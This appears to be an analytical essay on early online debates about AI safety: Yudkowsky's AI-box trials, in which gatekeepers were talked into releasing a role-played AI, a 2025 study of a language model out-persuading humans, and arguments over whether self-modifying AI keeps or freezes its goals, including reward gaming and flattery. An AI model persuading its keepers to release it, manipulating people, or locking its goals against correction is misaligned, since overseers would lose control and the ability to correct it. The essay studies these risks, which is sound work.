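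Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption software, raised the most useful objection. He was impressed, and wrote that he would never have believed a couple of hours' talk could change the mind of someone who seemed firmly committed. But he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They had said they were determined to keep the AI in, and he wanted to know why, and what they imagined would happen if they let it out. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the trial and offer reasons for refusing, so that readers could judge the gatekeeper's resolve.

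Yudkowsky called Finney's proposal a very interesting point, promised to suggest it next time, and added it to the protocol page as a reader's recommendation. The plan would measure the gatekeeper's starting position, which the first two trials did not do, without revealing anything the players said to each other. It would also make giving in harder, since the gatekeeper would have to back down in front of an audience.

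Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, had a similar thought about motivation and suggested a role-playing game with a richer setting, in which a committee or an audience talked to the AI through a computer link. He was ready to try it with his own gaming group, though he feared they would be too easy to persuade. Yudkowsky asked him to label any such result as role-playing, explaining that a game should give both sides a fair chance, but that the experiment could validly have shown that the AI's side had no chance of winning.

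Zero Powers asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he did not want people to read a transcript and say that it would never have worked on them. He thought they would find it harder to convince themselves that they were immune if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He also joked that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password".

Yudkowsky had a point that an argument that moved one person after hours of conversation may look feeble to someone reading it afterwards, and that the reader would learn little from this about how they would have behaved at the time. But while the transcript is secret, neither he nor the sceptics can use it to show whether they would have resisted or given in. Nobody else can check whether the gatekeeper took the part seriously or whether the reasons for release would carry over to a real AI.

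### What the releases can prove

Russell and McFadzean both said they would refuse to release the AI, and both released it. Assuming they were sincere, this refutes the claim that no one who had resolved to refuse could be persuaded in such a conversation. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everybody, so nobody needs a large sample or a transcript to reach this conclusion. As Finney pointed out, a superhuman mind should also be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

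Conclusions about a real box are less secure, because they depend on the keeper as well as the AI. Russell gave up $10 by releasing the AI, and McFadzean $20. A real keeper might believe that a mistake would kill everyone, which is a much stronger reason to refuse. But a real AI could offer real cures, so the temptation would be greater too. The trials do not show which would matter more. They are strong evidence against anyone's certainty that they could never give in, but they don't establish Yudkowsky's claim that a superhuman AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

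The two results are even less useful for estimating how often a keeper would fail. If gatekeepers like these released the AI half the time, two trials would both end in release one time in four. The two men were also not a random sample, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated an AI box and said they could not imagine a superhuman AI persuading them. That was sensible given that he wanted to change their minds, but it makes the results a poor guide to how a trained guard would behave. He told readers that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left them to decide whether that was better than no evidence.

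Yudkowsky later played three more trials after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. These gatekeepers seemed curious rather than truly convinced that he couldn't, but the money tempted him, and he checked that they could afford to lose it. He won the first trial and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved once he started losing. The losses make it harder to believe that he had arranged his earlier wins, since someone faking results would have had little reason to risk failure for large sums.

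The results also fit the suspicion that stakes matter. He won both of the low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones. But with so few games, chance is enough to explain the difference. If the money made no difference and three of the five games were going to end in release anyway, both low-stakes games would be among those three 30 per cent of the time. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

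The gatekeeper who lost the first expensive game later said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky would try to persuade him. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to win, and he still supported confining AI where it makes sense. So a gatekeeper who releases the AI in the game has not necessarily changed his mind about confinement, and he might not release a dangerous machine.

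Other people's trials were also mixed. According to the reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times and, like Yudkowsky, won many games but not all. Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. The page also links to posts from 2013 by a player called Tuxedage, whose titles record one loss, then two wins, then two more losses. These results make it hard to dismiss the first two releases as a fluke or as a talent unique to Yudkowsky. But the players, subjects and conditions varied too much to combine the results into a single success rate.

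Even a low rate of escape could be serious. Suppose an AI has a one per cent chance of persuading its keeper in any one conversation, independent of the others. After a hundred conversations, the chance that it has got out is 63 per cent. Better locks do not help if the keeper can be persuaded to open them. Requiring three keepers to agree would cut the risk in each conversation to one in a million if their decisions were independent, but they might not be, because an argument that persuades one person may well persuade the others. A project should therefore not rely on one person's resolve. A box can still reduce the danger from an AI that is only moderately cleverer than its keepers, or give them time to study it.

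*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people took an online quiz while a persuader argued for a particular answer, right or wrong. Some persuaders were humans who could earn bonuses for succeeding, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The quiz takers went along with the model more often than with the humans, even when it steered them towards wrong answers that cost them money. This is much better evidence than the box trials about how an AI compares with people, because both kinds of persuader faced the same task. But a person who is unsure of a quiz answer is easier to persuade than a gatekeeper who has decided in advance to refuse, so the experiment does not supply the missing rate either. Newer models have also surpassed the one tested, so the results may understate what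 current systems can do.

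## Could an AI's Friendliness survive self-modification, and could anyone check it?

A box could at best give its keepers more time to decide whether the AI's goals were good and whether they would stay good once it began rewriting itself. In February 2002 Zero Powers expressed doubt about Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would put human interests above its "own". Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would have no separate interests to set aside, because Friendliness would be what it wanted.

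### The case for stability

Yudkowsky expected an AI's Friendliness to last because its goals would also govern the changes it made to itself. Before rewriting itself, the AI would predict how the new version would behave and judge that behavior by its present goals. A version that cared less about people would do less for them, so a Friendly AI would reject it. Hibbard made a similar point that December when he suggested asking any sane mother whether she would alter her brain to stop loving her children.

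The argument is sound for an AI that predicts well, but it applies equally to harmful goals. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of Friendliness would protect the wrong idea. In *Creating Friendly AI*, whose first full version came out on 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky tried to prevent this by having the AI treat its description of Friendliness as a guess about something outside itself. The AI would use what its programmers told it as evidence to improve the guess, and could also ask whether they had made a mistake in building it. Yudkowsky wanted all of this in place before there was even a remote chance of a hard takeoff.

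### How a small error could grow

Goertzel admired the book, which included his remark that he had read nothing so intelligent about AI in many years. But he doubted its central argument, and he gave his reasons in *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a draft section of a book about his own AI, Novamente, which he posted to SL4 on 8 March. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but he thought its builders could approximate Yudkowsky's by keeping a goal called MaximizeFriendliness constantly active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as forms of it.

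He did not think this would be enough. If the AI makes a small mistake while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will use that weaker judgement to choose the next rewrite, and may approve a change it would once have rejected. Goertzel thought at least one such mistake was almost inevitable, and he wanted to know whether the mistakes would compound.

Goertzel thought it would be very hard to ensure that an AI never changed its concept of Friendliness, even if it were given the goal of preserving it, because a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. For example, an AI might keep the rule "do not harm people" word for word while its ideas of harm and of a person changed. Its behaviour would then change too, but anyone who inspected the rule would find it intact.

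His best remedy was continual contact with friendly humans, since people who regularly talk to each other tend to keep the same concepts. He admitted that this was no guarantee. Contact would also do less for an AI that thought much faster than people, because it could rewrite itself many times between conversations. And people might gradually adopt the AI's idea of Friendliness instead.

Some invented figures, which neither man used, illustrate how much depends on the size of later errors. They treat Friendliness as a quantity, although it isn't one, and each loss is a percentage of what remains.

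| Loss at each rewrite | Left after 10 rewrites | Left after 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 99% | 37% |
| 1% at first, then half the previous loss | 98% | 98% |
| 1% at first, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 97% | 93% |

The AI in the top row looks the best of the three after ten rewrites but is by far the worst after a thousand. Its keepers would therefore learn little from a short period of good behaviour about whether its goals were stable. They would need to know whether its errors were shrinking.

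As Goertzel understood him, Yudkowsky thought that an AI clever enough for sophisticated self-modification would make too few errors of inference for its idea of Friendliness to drift. Greater intelligence should help an AI predict what a rewrite will do. It helps less if the AI's standard for judging rewrites has changed, because the AI will then predict the result correctly and approve a rewrite it should reject. To notice the mistake, it needs outside evidence and must still care about that evidence. Yudkowsky's design provided for both, but its error-correcting machinery is part of the program that the AI rewrites.

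Yudkowsky had found another weak point himself in September 2000. The best way to play chess, or to do most other tasks, does not depend on whether the player is friendly or hostile. An AI would therefore learn a lot about its subgoals and very little about Friendliness, which Yudkowsky feared would stay "crystalline and brittle". This supports Goertzel's suspicion that a goal needs more than a place at the top of a hierarchy.

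### Is a goal system more like the weather or a mind?

The argument resumed on 3 May in a thread about supergoal stability, where Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. He wrote that people had made plausible general arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start can grow until it ruins the forecast. Goertzel thought everyone's intuitions about goal systems, including his own, were probably as unreliable as those arguments about the weather.

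Yudkowsky objected that a mind trying to improve itself, unlike the weather, makes choices and has reasons for each change. He argued that a designer who saw only random drift would overlook whatever kept the mind on course. He thought builders had to understand what makes a mind respond to moral arguments well enough to build that into an AI. They could not assume that an AI would have the right reasons for its changes, and they could not instill those reasons by moral argument, because only an AI that was already Friendly would listen.

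The two descriptions are compatible. Wind pushes an aircraft off course, but an autopilot can hold the heading by repeatedly measuring and correcting the error. Engineers can show that such a system is stable without predicting every gust, so Yudkowsky was right that the comparison with weather leaves out something important. But an autopilot with a faulty compass will steadily hold the wrong heading. Goertzel had objected in March that a rewrite might damage the AI's judgement of Friendliness, which corresponds to the compass, and Yudkowsky did not address this in his May reply.

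### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel made his own proposal in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, the May 2002 essay in which he called a hard takeoff plausible. He asked which values were likely to survive repeated self-modification, and how to give them to an AI. He separated basic values from the rules that people derive from them. Nearly all humans value human life, for example, but they disagree about the rules on capital punishment and abortion.

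Goertzel's answer relied on his theory that a mind is a *dual network*, a hierarchy of concepts overlaid on a web of associations. Concepts become more abstract towards the top of the hierarchy, and the parts of the mind that handle an abstract concept tend to control the parts that handle its special cases. He thought a stable set of values should have the same structure, with the most general values at the top. Yudkowsky wanted to put kindness to humans above more general values such as creating new ideas, and Goertzel thought self-modification would soon overturn that order.

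Goertzel sorted the values he favoured by how easily programmers could build them in. The Easy values were creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of patterns, preserving patterns that had proved valuable, and staying healthy. A program can measure these mathematically from the start. Health had to be a basic value because Goertzel's prototypes had to treat using up all their memory as bad immediately, long before they could work out that an AI needs to function in order to help others.

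The Hard values concerned life and the happiness of others. A young AI would have no concept of either, so programmers could not tell it to take pleasure in them. Novamente's builders could connect a component called a PleasureNode directly to the Easy values. For the Hard values, they could wait until the AI had formed its own concept of human happiness and then connect that. Goertzel doubted this would work. The concept would be spread across many parts of the system, so programmers would struggle to find it and might change it by connecting it, and the AI might later undo the connection.

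He preferred training, in which teachers would directly raise the AI's pleasure when it was around living things or happy people. The AI would need senses good enough to recognise happiness, which Novamente did not yet have. He warned that without them, an AI might become superhuman at mathematics but never learn to tell whether a person was happy.

Even if Goertzel was right about which values last, those values would do little to protect people. An AI that loved new and diverse patterns might keep humans for their variety, or replace them with something more varied. Goertzel saw part of this problem, noting that an AI that valued life in general might value human life about as much as humans value the lives of cows. He hoped that training and compassion would make up for this, but he placed these among the values less likely to survive. He wrote that it was "anybody's guess" whether an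 AI would keep any of its values through drastic changes.

In *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 6 May that Goertzel had confused two kinds of hierarchy. One sorts concepts from general to particular, and the other records which events lead to which. A goal can be the purpose of many actions without being an abstract concept. Yudkowsky thought that goals usually involve *basic-level categories*, the most general ones that a person can still picture. "Chair" is one, because people can picture a chair but not furniture in general.

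He argued that much of Friendliness was at this level for humans, and that the AI might come to see it that way too. If it did not, programmers could tie the abstract parts to concrete examples and correct the AI's judgements, even if only by pressing a yes or no button.

Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange. Parents may arrange their whole lives around one child, which is a very concrete goal, and reflection does not usually persuade them to pursue the preservation of patterns instead. This counts against any general rule that abstract values control concrete ones. But Goertzel also thought kindness to humans would be unnatural for a mind unlike ours, and the example of human parents is not evidence about that. The button is also a weak safeguard, because it can teach an AI to get approval, and programmers cannot reliably judge proposals they do not understand.

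### Hibbard and the values behind learning

Hibbard joined the argument in December 2002. He thought the key to safety was controlling the values that reinforce a machine's learning. In reinforcement learning, a machine becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that brings a reward, and in Hibbard's plan the reward was human happiness. *Magical Categories* quotes a 2001 version of the plan, in which simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their emotional values.

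Yudkowsky replied that such a system would stop learning values as soon as it could rewrite itself. Its reinforcement machinery exists to change its goals in response to events, but the AI judges every proposal by the goals it has now. A future self with different goals would do less to achieve the current goals, so the AI would remove the machinery. Yudkowsky wrote that it "flash-freezes itself". He used the same reasoning to argue for stability, but in this design it meant that the AI would preserve its builders' mistakes.

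Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had imagined too crude a learner. A capable learner has to solve the *temporal credit assignment problem*, which means working out which past actions led to a much later reward. This requires a model of the world, which also lets the learner plan. Yudkowsky answered that he had already assumed such a model and that it made no difference, since good planning would only help the AI see that reinforcement threatened its current goals.

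Hibbard accepted that the AI would refuse changes that harmed its values, and considered this an advantage because it would lock the machine into serving human happiness. He pointed out that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection, that values might drift. The two criticisms apply to different designs. An AI whose goals are whatever its rewards have taught it so far has a reason to freeze them, while an AI with the fixed goal of making people happy has a reason to keep learning what makes them happy. Hibbard meant the second design, so Yudkowsky's objection was weaker than it looked, though Hibbard granted that nobody could prove the goal would not drift.

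Yudkowsky's other, more damaging question was what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people wanted, and how the design would recover from its programmers' philosophical errors. Hibbard replied that getting what he wanted made him happy, but it might be easier for a machine to produce the feeling of happiness than to give people what they want. Hibbard agreed that errors were a major issue for any design and referred to two sections of his book, one on failures and one on mental illness.

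In May 2003 Yudkowsky described how such an error might look. A machine whose goal was the outward signs of happiness could achieve it with a euphoric drug, or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He added that the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people. Hibbard later replied, in a passage that *Magical Categories* quotes, that a recogniser more accurate than any human would not mistake a microscopic smiling face for a happy person. He was right about the recogniser, but the machine's goal must also be what the recogniser was supposed to detect, rather than anything that earns a high score.

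The way developers now train language models resembles Hibbard's two stages. One network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then use its scores to reinforce the behaviour of another. This method has produced useful and mostly cooperative systems, which counts in Hibbard's favour. It also produces models that flatter their users or exploit faults in the scoring, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's objection.

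### Could anyone check?

Goertzel concluded from his comparison with the weather that the real study of goal stability would begin only when researchers had AIs of perhaps chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on. He also expected an AI to understand human knowledge long before it could drastically rewrite its own code, which would leave time for such work. Yudkowsky expected it to understand code first, in which case it might be able to change its goals before it understood what people were trying to teach it.

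Yudkowsky answered the proposal itself by arguing that nobody could create a Friendly AI without first understanding why it would be Friendly. Researchers could not gain that understanding from experiments that tested only for drift. His later example of the mannequins gives another reason for caution, since a weak AI may behave well only because it has no opportunity to behave badly. Experiments are still worth doing, because if the goals of a chimpanzee-level AI drifted, its makers would have a clear warning. But even if those goals held steady, a more powerful AI's goals might drift.

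Anyone who wanted to prove mathematically that an AI would stay Friendly would first need an exact definition of Friendliness, and probably an exact description of the world in which the AI would act, but nobody on SL4 had either.

No SL4 thread from mid-2002 is known to discuss who should judge an AI safe to release, but two messages from that June are relevant. On the Extropians list, Eugen Leitl told Yudkowsky that any AI he made would be his alone. Yudkowsky considered that part of the problem to be solved, and thought the result could be the same whichever competent group did the work. Outsiders would still need a way to tell whether a group was competent.

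In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) reluctantly agreed with Stephen Reed that a researcher who honestly believed in a military project could build a Friendly AI for it. The AI might advise a commander or even control a weapon without being morally damaged. This view depends heavily on the researcher's sincerity, which is at least as hard to inspect as an AI's goals. Hibbard wanted a public check instead, and argued in his *SIAI critique* of May 2003 that safe AI would need regulation. A regulator could stop a careless project but would still need a test for Friendliness, which nobody had.

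### Changes of mind

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had changed his approach in late 2002, at about the time of his exchange with Hibbard. He recalled looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing that they would have been fatal. He had made careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake and going ahead at full speed. In 2002 he concluded that being more careful than his rivals was no protection, and that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe. He wrote this account six years later, but it fits his question to Hibbard about programmers' errors.

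Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, said that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected someone else to build a powerful AI first. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a component to add later, because doing the right thing had to be the whole design. His answer explains why he would not build an AI first and make it safe afterwards, but it does not show how to avoid the problem Legg raised.

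In 2002, Goertzel wrote that keeping the full meaning of Friendliness constant through major rewrites was probably impossible. By 2010 he was more hopeful about theory. *Risks from computers like Terminator II* (2010) records that he thought an AI could be "stable by design" and had a partly formal argument for one such system, GOLEM.

In 2024 he proposed giving an AI *metagoals*, or goals about how its other goals may change. Some would lead it towards a stable set of goals, and others would limit how quickly its goals could evolve. He recommended combining the two kinds, which addresses both his old worry about drift and Yudkowsky's about freezing.

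Part of the mathematics comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Roughly, if every application of a process brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it always leads to the same final point. In the middle row of the table, for example, each loss is half the one before, so the losses can never total more than two per cent. The theorem does not show that an AI's rewrites would meet the condition, or that the final goals would be good, since a process can converge just as reliably on bad goals.

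Researchers now have capable AIs, so they could study the question by experiment, as Goertzel wanted in 2002. They could let a language model choose many changes to itself, one after another, judging each by the standard it held at the time. If they kept a copy of the original model, they could compare its judgements with the modified model's after each round and see whether the differences were shrinking.
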